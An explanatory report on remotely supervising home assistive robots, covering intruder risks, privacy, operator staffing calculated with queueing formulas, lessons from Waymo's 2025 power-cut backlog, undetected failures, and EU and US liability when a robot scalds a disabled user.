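All of these arrangements assume that only approved people can connect. Techdirt's *Robot Vacuums That Collect Photos, Videos And Audio Of Users* reports that vacuums of this kind started yelling obscenities and chasing dogs. An ordinary fault is unlikely to make a vacuum swear, so an intruder had probably taken over the speaker and wheels. In the magazine's original report on the leak, quoted by beSpacific's *Robot vacuum companies say your images are safe*, Dennis Giese, who studies robot vacuum security, said that the vacuums have powerful sensors and can drive around a home while "you have no way to control that".

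A person who can't move away from a robot arm, as a dog can from a vacuum, needs limits that an intruder can't switch off. The arm's speed and force limits and the user's stop control should work no matter who sends the commands, and restarting the arm after a stop should require someone in the room or a separate approval. An app setting isn't enough, because anyone who steals the owner's password may be able to change it.

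### The room where nobody can look

People often need help in the rooms they most want to keep private. Respondents to the first survey by Butler and colleagues worried significantly more about an operator in the bedroom or bathroom than in the kitchen or living room. But if a no-go zone keeps the robot out of the bathroom and someone falls there, a remote operator can send the robot only as far as the door.

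Letting the robot work where the operator can't look is riskier than keeping it out, which at least prevents it from hurting anyone inside. Tau says its technicians monitor its robots to keep people and machines from getting too close, and can make a robot lie down if something goes wrong. With the picture off, a technician couldn't see when to do that.

An emergency override would solve part of the problem, but false alarms could make it intrusive. Suppose a fall sensor lets the operator see into the bathroom, and it gives two false alarms a week and detects one real fall a year. The operator would look into the bathroom more than a hundred times for each real fall. It would be better for the operator to speak to the resident first. If there is no answer within thirty seconds, the operator could see a depth image, and then a clear one if the resident appears to be on the floor.

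The man with the cup needs remote help in his bedroom, so he could close it to remote viewers only at certain times, such as while a caregiver is washing him and can deal with the robot in person. If he wants an hour when nobody can look in and no caregiver is there, the arm should first put down whatever it is holding, fold itself away from the bed, and stay there until he lets someone see the room again.

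## One operator for many robots

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Shanghai AI Laboratory in which two people supervise twelve robots at once. The robots practise laboratory chores, such as putting a beaker in a fridge, and learn each time a person steps in to rescue them. Companies that put robots in homes need a similar ratio, because few families could pay for an operator of their own.

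### Two people and twelve robots

The teleoperator sits in one place with a virtual-reality headset and takes over only the robots that are in trouble. Training her can take weeks or months, because the robots will copy her habits, such as slowing down before she slides a test tube into its hole.

The floor operator stays among the robots and has watched them long enough to know where they usually fail. When one is about to fail, he presses a key on a portable keyboard. The robot cancels its planned movements and waits, the teleoperator's headset switches to the robot's cameras, and she takes control. If the floor operator has to put objects back, the robot locks itself so that he can reach in safely. A small AI model, trained on the moments when he pressed the key, can also call the teleoperator.

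Afterwards another model, VLAC-CUT, goes through the recordings of the robots working alone and keeps only the parts where a robot made progress or recovered from a mistake. The next version of the robots' control program trains on those parts together with the human rescues.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Completed per hour, before and after | Human rescues used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
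| Put a beaker in the fridge | 20% | 80% | 10, 42 | 443 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 90% | 13, 42 | 302 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 95% | 14, 37 | 652 |
| Set up a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66, 112 | 230 |

These gains are large, but every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per task, so the difference between 80% and 90% could easily be chance. Zhai and colleagues measured how well the robots learned, but not how long a stuck robot waited for the teleoperator.

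A home has no floor operator. The man with the cup could call for a takeover by voice, but he can't reset anything. When a robot in Shanghai drops a beaker, someone a few steps away clears it up, and the teleoperator moves on to the next robot. Twelve robots in twelve flats would need twelve people nearby to do the same. Without them, the teleoperator would get every problem, including those a person there could fix by hand in seconds. So a company can't apply the Shanghai ratio to homes.

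### How many robots one person can serve

A rough upper limit depends on how long a robot works unaided and how long each intervention takes. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) calls the first *neglect tolerance*, the time from an operator's command until the robot's performance drops noticeably. The second is *interaction effort*. If the robot stops working while it gets help, the largest number of robots one person can serve is

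$$N = \frac{T_u + T_i}{T_i}$$

where $T_u$ is the unaided time and $T_i$ the time each intervention takes. A robot that works for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so she can serve at most ten.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier version by Olson and Wood, who divided unaided time by interaction time. In their tests, people directed simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of adding robots declined after about eight.

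The number of robots one person can supervise varies widely. In a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the limit was 2.3 robots per person if the robots could make their own plans and 1.7 if they couldn't. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while learning to handle objects. It needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of work with a disk, and 42 seconds in 1,365 with a test tube. At those rates, one person could serve well over 100 robots handling disks, but only about 30 handling test tubes.

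Both numbers are based on the assumption that robots get stuck one at a time. *Reverse to Advance* notes that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot can wait.

### A queue for a hundred robots

Suppose a company has 100 robots in 100 homes, each robot asks for help twice an hour, and an operator needs three minutes to handle each request. That makes 200 requests and 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep ten operators busy without a pause.

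Ten operators wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and an operator who is idle at 10:05 can't save those minutes for a rush at 10:20. With only ten, the queue would tend to grow for as long as the service ran.

Call centres use a formula called Erlang C, named after a Danish telephone engineer, to work out how many more people they need. The share of requests that have to wait is

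$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

where $c$ is the number of operators and $a$ is the work measured in operators, here 10. The average wait over all requests, including those answered at once, is

$$W = \frac{C\,s}{c-a}$$

where $s$ is the average time per request, here 180 seconds.

With 12 operators, about 45% of requests wait. The average wait is 40 seconds, counting requests answered immediately, but about three requests an hour would wait for more than five minutes. With 15 operators, about 10% of requests wait, and the average is about four seconds.

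The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary randomly around three minutes. It also assumes that any operator can take any request, that requests are handled in order of arrival, and that no request is withdrawn. Finally, it treats the number of robots as unlimited. Because a robot already in the queue can't make a second request, the formula somewhat overstates the waits.

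Keeping 12 operators on duty day and night for 100 robots takes about 50 employees working 40 hours a week, or one for every two robots. If an operator's time costs $30 an hour, each household would have to pay about $2,600 a month.

How often robots need help matters far more than how many robots there are. An arm that gets stuck once a day needs three minutes of help. A hundred of these arms would produce about four requests an hour, and one operator could answer them with an average wait of about 47 seconds. The operator's time would cost each household $216 a month, though the company would need a second operator to cover breaks.

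### The cost of an unfamiliar home

Remote operators already supervise robots in Japanese convenience stores. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robots that restock drinks from behind the shelves. When one drops a can, an operator in Manila puts on a headset and picks it up remotely. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes a report that around 60 workers monitor robots in a business with more than 300 stores, or roughly five stores per worker. If they work in shifts, each covers more stores while on duty.

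Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports that the robots falter about 4% of the time. If that means 4% of their working time, one operator could serve at most 25 robots. If it means 4% of the drinks they handle, the operator's workload depends on how long each rescue takes. NVIDIA earlier reported that the robots restock drinks successfully more than 98% of the time and that a busy store needs more than 1,000 drinks restocked a day. At a 4% failure rate, such a store would need about 40 rescues a day, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each.

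These operators' work is easier in one respect, because drinks shelves look much the same in every shop. In a home, the operator has to find out which cup the user means, whether his left arm hurts, and whether the dark patch on the floor is a rug or a spill. If this adds a minute to each request, the work from the 100 robots rises from 10 operators' worth to 13.3, and a team of 12 can no longer keep up.

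A company could avoid the extra minute by giving each operator a fixed group of homes. But small teams use their time less efficiently, since one team may have a queue while another is idle. The table compares the options using the same formula.

| Staffing for 100 robots | Time per request | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of 15, if every home is familiar | 3 minutes | 10% | 4 seconds |
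| One team of 15, homes unfamiliar | 4 minutes | 57% | 81 seconds |
| One team of 16, homes unfamiliar | 4 minutes | 39% | 35 seconds |
| Four teams of 4, each with 25 familiar homes | 3 minutes | 32% | 38 seconds |

With 16 operators, the four small teams answer almost as quickly as the single large one, then finish a minute sooner because they know the home. The small teams would lose this advantage if operators left as often as paid caregivers do, or if understanding an unfamiliar home took only ten extra seconds instead of a minute. No source here measures this time, and a company should find out before it decides on its teams.

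### When all the robots ask together

Erlang C does not apply when one event stops many robots. If all 100 robots need help at the same moment and each request takes exactly three minutes, 12 operators handle them in batches. The average wait is about 11 minutes, and the last four robots wait 24 minutes. Adding three operators cuts the ordinary wait from 40 seconds to four, but in this case it would reduce the longest wait only to 18 minutes. Starting every request within three minutes would take 50 operators.

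Remote operators can fall behind when many robots need help at once. This happened at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and their requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". The backlog delayed the answers, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area and instructed its cars to pull over.

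Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars handled the early stages of the power cut well, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Requests overloaded the remote staff as the power cut continued into the evening. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes in the company's data. Some cars blocked emergency crews. Waymo's account omits the number of requests and the number of staff on duty, so nobody outside the company can check whether a few more staff would have helped.

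People trying to reach Waymo also had to wait. The city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call took 53 minutes to get through. According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests had delayed the hotline too. A home service should therefore keep a separate line for users and caregivers, so that someone trapped under a robot's arm doesn't have to wait behind robots that need help with minor tasks.

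Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". The cars stopped and requested confirmation, as designed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution and says it is now adapting them to its larger fleet. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they request confirmation less often. A safety check that adds little work for staff supervising 50 robots can overwhelm them when there are 3,000, so a company has to recalculate the workload each time its fleet grows.

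Home robots share many causes of failure. An internet provider may go down, or a software update may make every robot worse at recognising cups. Breakfast puts a milder strain on operators every day. If each robot asked for help three times in the breakfast hour instead of twice, handling the requests would take 15 operators, and a team of 12 would fall behind until the meal was over.

A power cut disrupts a home service more than a software fault does because it can also disconnect the robots from their operators. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a power cut in San Francisco took out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A robot that loses both Wi-Fi and mobile data can't join the queue for an operator. The backup people nearby would also get many calls at once if they all worked for the same agency.

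The company can plan which requests to answer first. Suppose ten of the 100 stopped robots have an arm touching someone or a hot drink in the gripper. If operators answer in order of arrival, those ten users wait 11 minutes on average, like everyone else. If the robots report their situation and urgent requests go first, all ten get an operator immediately. This works only if there are no more than 12 urgent requests and the robots can identify which ones are urgent.

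Every robot also has to be able to wait. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, says a truck that gets no answer must still get itself to safety, for example by leaving the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A home robot also needs a safe waiting state, which it should be able to hold for at least as long as the longest wait the company expects. For the 100 robots and 12 operators, that is at least 24 minutes, and considerably more if some requests take ten minutes rather than three.

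### Answering requests and watching screens

In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per worker. The workers answer requests rather than watching the cars continuously. They mostly give information that the car can accept or reject, and the car does all the driving. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so the workers have less than two minutes per ride on average. A home robot operator who has to steer an arm around a bedside lamp needs more time than a Waymo worker who confirms that a junction is clear.

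*Attune* (2026) calls answering alerts in this way "managing by exception." An operator who answers requests can leave 99 homes alone while she works in one. The queue calculation doesn't cover continuous monitoring, because she would stop watching the other homes as soon as she started to help somebody.

The time an operator can spend watching each home also falls quickly as homes are added. If she has 20 homes on her screens and looks at each for three seconds in turn, each home goes unwatched for 57 seconds of every minute. She won't see a failure that starts while she is looking elsewhere for about half a minute on average, which is far too long if a robot's arm is pressing on someone's chest. Even when she looks at that home, she may miss the failure, as most people in the caregiver experiment did when an obstacle lay on the floor in the robot's path.

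She also has to judge when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices took over early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. The difference was statistically significant, though expertise explained much less of the variation than the situation did. Waiting is sensible when a robot is crossing an empty room, because it may recover by itself and the operator stays free to help other robots. But when a robot is holding a spoon near someone's mouth, stepping in early is safer. A company that rewards operators for fewer or shorter interventions would discourage them from doing so.

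### Failures that never reach the queue

A robot that reports success while the cup is still on the shelf does not request help. The floor operator in Shanghai can see such a mistake from across the room, but in a home the company often has to rely on the robot's software to detect it.

VLAC-CUT gives some idea of how hard it is for software to recognise a failure. Zhai and colleagues tested how well it judged whether attempts had succeeded, using 3,515 recordings that it hadn't trained on. Its F1 score, which falls when a model misses real cases or raises false alarms, was 90% for successes but only 61% for failures or unfinished attempts.

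Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the general-purpose models in the comparison, judged more of the endings correctly overall (87% against 84%), but it scored only 42% on failures. The large majority of the recorded attempts had succeeded, so a model could score well overall while missing many failures. A company that advertises a robot's accuracy at checking its own work should therefore report its accuracy on failures separately. The models in this test were also judging finished recordings, whereas a home robot has to notice a failure while it can still do something about it.

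Unreported failures make a service look better than it is. If the robots recognise nine out of ten of their failures, and those account for the 200 requests an hour, another 22 failures an hour go unreported. These add nothing to the average wait, so a robot that got worse at noticing its mistakes would shorten the queue.

The company can detect some failures that a robot doesn't report. Each robot can send a signal every few seconds, and an alarm can go off at the centre if the signals stop. The centre can also set a time limit for each job. If fetching water normally takes four minutes and the robot hasn't finished after eight, software can request help for it. The time limit catches a robot stuck under the bed, but not one that puts an empty cup on the table and registers the job as finished.

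Someone has to look at the result to catch failures the robot doesn't notice. An operator could check each of 100 robots for 20 seconds every hour, which would add a little over half an operator's work. But she would be looking into every home 24 times a day, and a failure could still go unseen for almost an hour. A robot that brings water could instead ask the user whether it arrived, and treat no answer as a request for help. This takes less of the operator's time and is less intrusive. Some users can reply in a word, but a woman with dementia may say yes because she remembers yesterday's glass, and her empty cup will probably stay on the table until a caregiver sees it.

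## Who answers for an injury when nobody was watching

Suppose the man with the robot arm beside his bed asks for tea at eleven, when nobody else is in the flat. On the way to him, the full mug starts to slip in the gripper, and ninety seconds later it tips over and scalds his thighs. He calls an ambulance by voice, but he can't pull the wet blanket off, so the burn deepens until the crew arrives.

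The same spill could happen under four kinds of supervision:

- His sister had connected through her tablet. The robot sent her a picture, and she tapped "continue".
- An operator who works for the robot's maker was steering the arm.
- The robot had requested help, but his sister's phone was on silent and the company's operators were all busy.
- The robot never requested help, because its software registered a firm grip.

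He may have a claim against the maker in all four cases. He may also have one against his sister or the operator's employer, depending on what they had agreed to do and what they could have done in ninety seconds.

### The claim against the maker in Europe

In the EU, an injured person would rely mainly on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took care. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so a robot sold this autumn stays under the 1985 directive. The older law doesn't require proof of carelessness either, but it doesn't mention software and gives injured people much less help with evidence.

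The injured person has to prove that the robot was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts also have to consider the needs of the people the product is meant for. If a robot is sold to people who can't jump out of the way, letting a mug slip is strong evidence of a defect, even though it would be only a nuisance to someone more mobile.

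Software counts as a product too. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. So the man could claim against the company that built the arm, the one that wrote its grasping software, or both. If the maker is outside the EU, he can also claim against the importer. Someone who orders a robot directly from an American website may have no importer to claim against.

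Under the directive, a maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and this was still within the maker's control. For example, if the maker's update weakened a robot's grip in March, the maker can't escape liability by proving that the robot worked well when it was sold in January.

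The rules on evidence may help him most. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as gripper readings, video and the times of any requests for help. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
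- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

If the technology is so complex that the injured person would still have excessive difficulty proving his case, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

A robot that drops a mug it was supposed to carry has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way. The maker might argue that its manual prohibits hot drinks. That helps its case, but courts also consider foreseeable use, and a maker can easily foresee that someone will ask a drinks-carrying robot for tea.

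### How the supervisor changes the case

The directive covers makers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, but not a relative who made a mistake. Claims against her depend on each country's law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on fault in AI cases. The table shows whom the man might claim against besides the maker.

| Supervision at the time | Who else could be liable | Ground | What he would have to prove |
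|---|---|---|---|
| His sister had connected | His sister | Negligence | She could see the mug slipping, and a careful relative would have stopped the arm in time |
| A company operator was steering | The operator's employer | The employee's negligence | Careless steering caused the spill |
| A request was waiting | His sister, or the company running the service | Negligence, or a broken promise to respond | They had agreed to answer at that hour, and an answer would have prevented the burn |
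| The robot made no request | Probably nobody | None, unless someone had agreed to watch continuously | The robot should have noticed the slip, which is part of his claim against the maker |

His sister's liability depends heavily on the picture she saw. If it showed the mug from behind, she had no reason to think the mug was slipping, and a court is unlikely to hold her to the standard of a trained operator. The design may then be at fault, because the robot's interface did not show her the danger before she approved the step.

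A mistake by the company's operator raises a harder legal problem. A recital in the 2022 draft of the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, excludes "services as such" but treats some digital services as components of a product. The maker must control the service, and the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it. The draft's example is traffic data for a navigation system.

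The video link and the software that carries the operator's commands fit that description well. But the operator's hand movement may be more like a mistake by a visiting cleaner. If a court agrees, the man has to prove that the operator was careless, and he loses the directive's presumptions for that part of his case. He has good reason to make both claims, particularly as the maker and the operator's employer may be the same company.

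If a request was waiting, 90 seconds may have been long enough for someone to help. Suppose his sister needs 20 seconds to pick up her tablet, 15 to understand the picture and 5 to act. She could have acted with 50 seconds to spare. But if her only control is a stop button, the arm would have stopped and still dropped the mug. Missing the call would then have made no difference to the burn, even if she had promised to answer it.

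The company's own staffing figures could support the man's claim. In the earlier example of 100 robots and 12 operators, about three requests an hour wait for more than five minutes. A company with figures like these knows that some robots will wait longer than ninety seconds. If it sells a robot that can't safely hold a mug for that long or put it down, the man has a good argument that the design is defective, and he doesn't have to show that any operator was slow.

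When the robot never requests help, neither the man nor the maker can blame a distracted helper. The maker may argue instead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some countries don't allow that defence, and it would be weak here because robot developers have known for years that software can mistake a failed grasp for a successful one.

### Sharing the bill

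Under the directive, another person's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. Suppose the burn costs the man €100,000, and a court considers the maker 70% responsible and the man's sister 30%. He can claim the whole €100,000 from the maker. National law may then let the maker recover €30,000 from her.

An injured user's own fault can reduce his compensation, and so can the fault of "any person for whom the injured person is responsible". This could matter to disabled people who employ their own assistants, because an employer is often responsible for what employees do at work. If an assistant he employs had agreed to answer the robot's calls and ignored one, the maker could argue for a deduction. Its case would be much weaker if his sister, whom he doesn't employ, had missed the call.

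### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. A claim for negligence requires a duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm caused by that failure. In a product claim over a robot's design, an injured person in many states has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A lidded cup, a gripper that senses slipping, or a tray beside the bed would be a plausible and ordinary alternative.

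Discovery, the American procedure for exchanging evidence before a trial, already gives claimants broad access to a company's records. American claimants have no general equivalent of the EU presumption for complex technology, but some courts let a jury infer a defect from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without one. A robot dropping a mug could plausibly qualify.

Many states make each party pay only its own share in at least some cases. If the man's injury cost him $100,000 and the same 70–30 split applied, he would get $70,000 from the maker and have to seek the other $30,000 from his sister. A maker sued in one of those states therefore has a financial reason to show that a relative was supervising. In the EU, showing this doesn't reduce what the maker has to pay the man, although it may help the maker recover money from his sister later.

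A sister usually has no legal duty to rescue her brother just because they are related. But American law often requires people who take on a protective task to do it with reasonable care if somebody relies on them. If the family cancelled a caregiver's visit because the sister had promised to answer the robot's calls, her promise carries much more legal weight than a casual offer to take a call if the robot gets stuck.

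### What a robot contract says about injuries

Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* cover Stretch 4, a newer version of the robot that Henry Evans tested at home. They describe it as "a potentially dangerous robot" and state, "Your safety while using any Product is your own responsibility." The company disclaims all responsibility for injuries as far as the law permits. It also limits any liability to the amount the buyer paid, even for negligence.

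The buyer must also indemnify Hello Robot, covering its losses and legal fees, if these result from the buyer's "acts or omissions in connection with the Product". Suppose the man's sister bought the robot. He has signed nothing, so he can probably sue without the cap applying to him. But if he wins, Hello Robot could demand the money from his sister, citing her missed call as an omission.

Using the robot at his bedside would also breach the terms. Hello Robot sells Stretch 4 only for professional evaluation, research and development in a "non-residential environment", partly because US regulators have not yet authorised it under their radio rules. The indemnity covers losses arising from any breach, so the company could use it against a family that had otherwise done nothing wrong. Under the terms, disputes go to a private arbitrator in Martinez, California, who also decides who pays for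 the arbitration.

Courts may not enforce all of this. Nearly every American state has adopted a commercial code under which courts presume that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair. Hello Robot could argue that a robot sold only to professionals isn't a consumer good. In the EU, where it also sells robots, the new product liability directive prevents a company from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Other laws would determine whether Hello Robot could still enforce the indemnity against the buyer.

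1X's pre-order terms limit the company's liability to the customer's deposit. That clause covers only the reservation, so a disabled customer should check the later terms of sale for any indemnity before agreeing to make a relative the robot's supervisor.

### The supervision that machinery law requires

Safety law matters to the man's claim because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule can be presumed defective. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, will contain the main EU rules for machines from 20 January 2027. It addresses supervision directly, but only for "autonomous mobile machinery", which moves around and carries out its essential safety functions without constant human involvement. A humanoid or a wheeled robot with an arm could fit that definition, but an arm bolted to a bedside table doesn't.

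Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which the regulation defines as "remote non permanent surveillance". The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movements, and an alert when a dangerous situation needs intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position and state, and may take these actions only when they can see the area where the machine is working, directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to operate when the function isn't active.

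The requirement allows a robot to work while nobody is watching, as long as the function is active, because surveillance doesn't have to be continuous. It sets no response time and no limit on how many robots one person can supervise. If a robot sent a correct alert to a supervisor who was asleep, the maker might still argue that the function was active.

The viewing requirement could also conflict with privacy. If the man blocks the camera in his bedroom, a remote supervisor can't see the working area and so can't restart the robot or move it away. But the regulation requires autonomous machines to perform their safety functions by themselves, even when a remote supervisor gives an order.

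An operator who guides a robot's arm by remote control is doing more than supervising. The operator would be closer to what the regulation calls a driver, and other rules apply. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a validation signal doesn't arrive within a set time.

The general safety rules would help the man more, because they also cover machines that don't move around. Designers must make sure that an object held by the machine doesn't fall, even when the power or network fails. They must also prevent hazards from "reasonably foreseeable human errors" during operation and avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A missed phone call is an easily foreseeable error, so if the regulation covers his robot, he can argue that a design that scalds him when his sister misses a call breaks these rules.

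### Which rules cover a home robot

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment law covers them. A humanoid sold to do laundry may count as a household appliance, as a vacuum cleaner does, and its Wi-Fi brings it under radio-equipment law. If so, its maker would have to meet the safety requirements of radio-equipment law but not the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervision. Authorities might decide that a walking robot with arms is too different from a vacuum cleaner to count as an appliance. Until they do, a buyer can't assume that the rules on supervision apply.

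Whether a robot is a medical device depends mostly on the purpose its maker gives it. EU law includes products intended to treat an illness or compensate for a disability. An arm sold to help people with paralysis eat and drink probably qualifies, but a NEO sold for housework doesn't become a medical device because a disabled person buys it. These are the likely results for three kinds of robot:

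| Robot | Medical device? | Rules on the supervisory function? | AI Act's rules for high-risk systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside arm sold to help disabled people eat | Probably | No, because it doesn't move around | Possibly, if an outside body has to approve it |
| Humanoid sold to households for chores | No | Uncertain, because of the appliance exclusion | Probably not |
| Wheeled robot sold to care agencies for fetching | Probably not, unless the maker claims a medical purpose | Probably | Only through future changes to the Machinery Regulation |

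The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes understanding their limits, guarding against trusting them too much, and being able to stop them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these rules and largely removed machinery from their scope. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists separately, such as recruitment, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

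EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by that same day in 2028. Until then, AI in a care agency's wheeled robot has to meet the regulation's safety requirements but does not have to follow the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

The Commission may never carry over some of the AI Act's oversight rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts it has to carry over, which include record-keeping, the reporting of serious incidents, and design requirements such as human oversight. The list leaves out Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. A maker would have to build a robot that people can supervise, but the AI Act wouldn't require a care agency to provide anyone capable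 of supervising it.

The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes a humanoid sold for chores unlikely to be classed as high-risk. Outside approval no longer counts towards making the robot's AI high-risk if its maker needs that approval only because of radio interference or other risks unrelated to health and safety. Under the amended act, companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

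The man's sister, who helps from her tablet, has no oversight duties under the AI Act because she isn't a deployer. The act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A care agency can be a deployer, and so probably can a company whose employees operate robots in customers' homes. The sister could still be liable for negligence under national law.

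### The standard for personal care robots

Makers can use technical standards to show that they took recognised safety measures. The main one for home assistive robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. It covers robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry people, but it excludes medical devices. The feeding arm may count as a medical device, in which case the standard that seems to suit it best would not apply.

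ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly, and a draft was circulating by 2025. A buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to and which tasks the testing covered. A certificate for carrying objects around a room is weak evidence that a robot can safely hold tea above someone who can't move. Complying with a standard also doesn't automatically defeat a liability claim, because a court can still find the robot less safe than people are entitled to expect.

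### Blaming the sister who missed the call

After an injury, a caregiver or remote operator may be blamed for a robot they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' or pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped what they could see and do.

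The man's sister fits the description in several ways. She didn't choose the gripper, the ninety seconds or the number of operators on duty. But "no answer at 11:00" is much easier to understand than a fault in grasping software, and she is likely to blame herself before anyone else does. The maker's records may show exactly when she missed the call, but not that the robot went years without a slip sensor.

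She also differs from the people in Elish's examples, who were at the controls. She was somewhere else with her phone on silent, and she had full control over that phone. If she had promised to answer between ten and four, her brother relied on her, and she forgot, she would bear some responsibility, because people often make binding promises to look after each other.

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows that a supervisor can have a real duty to watch even when the system is badly designed. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed her in Arizona while driving itself. According to prosecutors, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Vasquez had accepted a paid job watching the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove, but it faced no criminal charge.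 Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's safety culture.

The sister has a much better case for leniency than Vasquez. She wasn't paid or trained, and she wasn't sitting in front of the controls. She may not have accepted the duty very freely either, if refusing meant her brother would spend six hours a day without a drink. Her promise can make her answerable for missing the call without making her answerable for the whole burn. A maker that relies on one relative answering the phone within ninety seconds to prevent a scald should bear most of the responsibility, because it could have had the robot put the mug down.

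### What logs can prove

Recording who had control may not be enough to keep people from becoming scapegoats, though makers might argue that it is. Logs would help the sister if they showed that the robot called her only after the mug had fallen. But an entry showing that she connected at 11:00:05 doesn't prove that she had control, because her picture may have frozen or the stop button may not have loaded. The maker also decides what the robot records, so the logs may contain more detail about a helper's behaviour than about the robot's.

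The Machinery Regulation requires makers of some autonomous machines to enable the recording of data about safety decisions and keep it for one year. They must also be able to trace certain interventions and versions of safety software for five years. "Intervention" probably means a change to software or hardware, so the rule may not require a record of a caregiver tapping "continue".

Both kinds of record exist "exclusively" to show national authorities that a machine complies with the regulation, which gives the man no right to see them himself. A court could order disclosure under the liability directive, but the maker may argue that the word "exclusively" rules this out. The directive generally gives him three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. But if he waits eighteen months, the maker may already have lawfully deleted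 the data about the robot's decisions. Within days of the accident, he or his lawyer should ask the company in writing to preserve everything.

### A written handover

A log shows what happened, while a handover record shows what someone had agreed to do. A robot service needs more detail than the call and arrival times that Ohio requires, because control of the arm can pass between several people within a minute. Each handover should record:

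- who gave up responsibility, who accepted it and at what time
- whether the new person agreed to answer calls, watch, steer the robot or come in person
- what the robot was doing and holding, and how close it was to the user
- what the new person could see, including the age of the last picture
- which controls worked, with a test of the stop button
- how long the robot could wait safely, and what it would do if nobody answered
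- when the responsibility would end, and who would take over next.

Accepting the role of supervisor should require a deliberate action. If the system calls the sister and she doesn't answer, it must not list her as the supervisor. She should also be able to accept only part of the job, such as answering the phone and driving over, but not steering the robot's arm near her brother's face.

The family can settle most of this in advance in a one-page agreement. The robot can then fill in the details that change, such as what it is holding. The man should be able to hear the record read aloud and object if it is wrong, since he may be the only witness. He should also have his own copy in case the company deletes its data or goes out of business.

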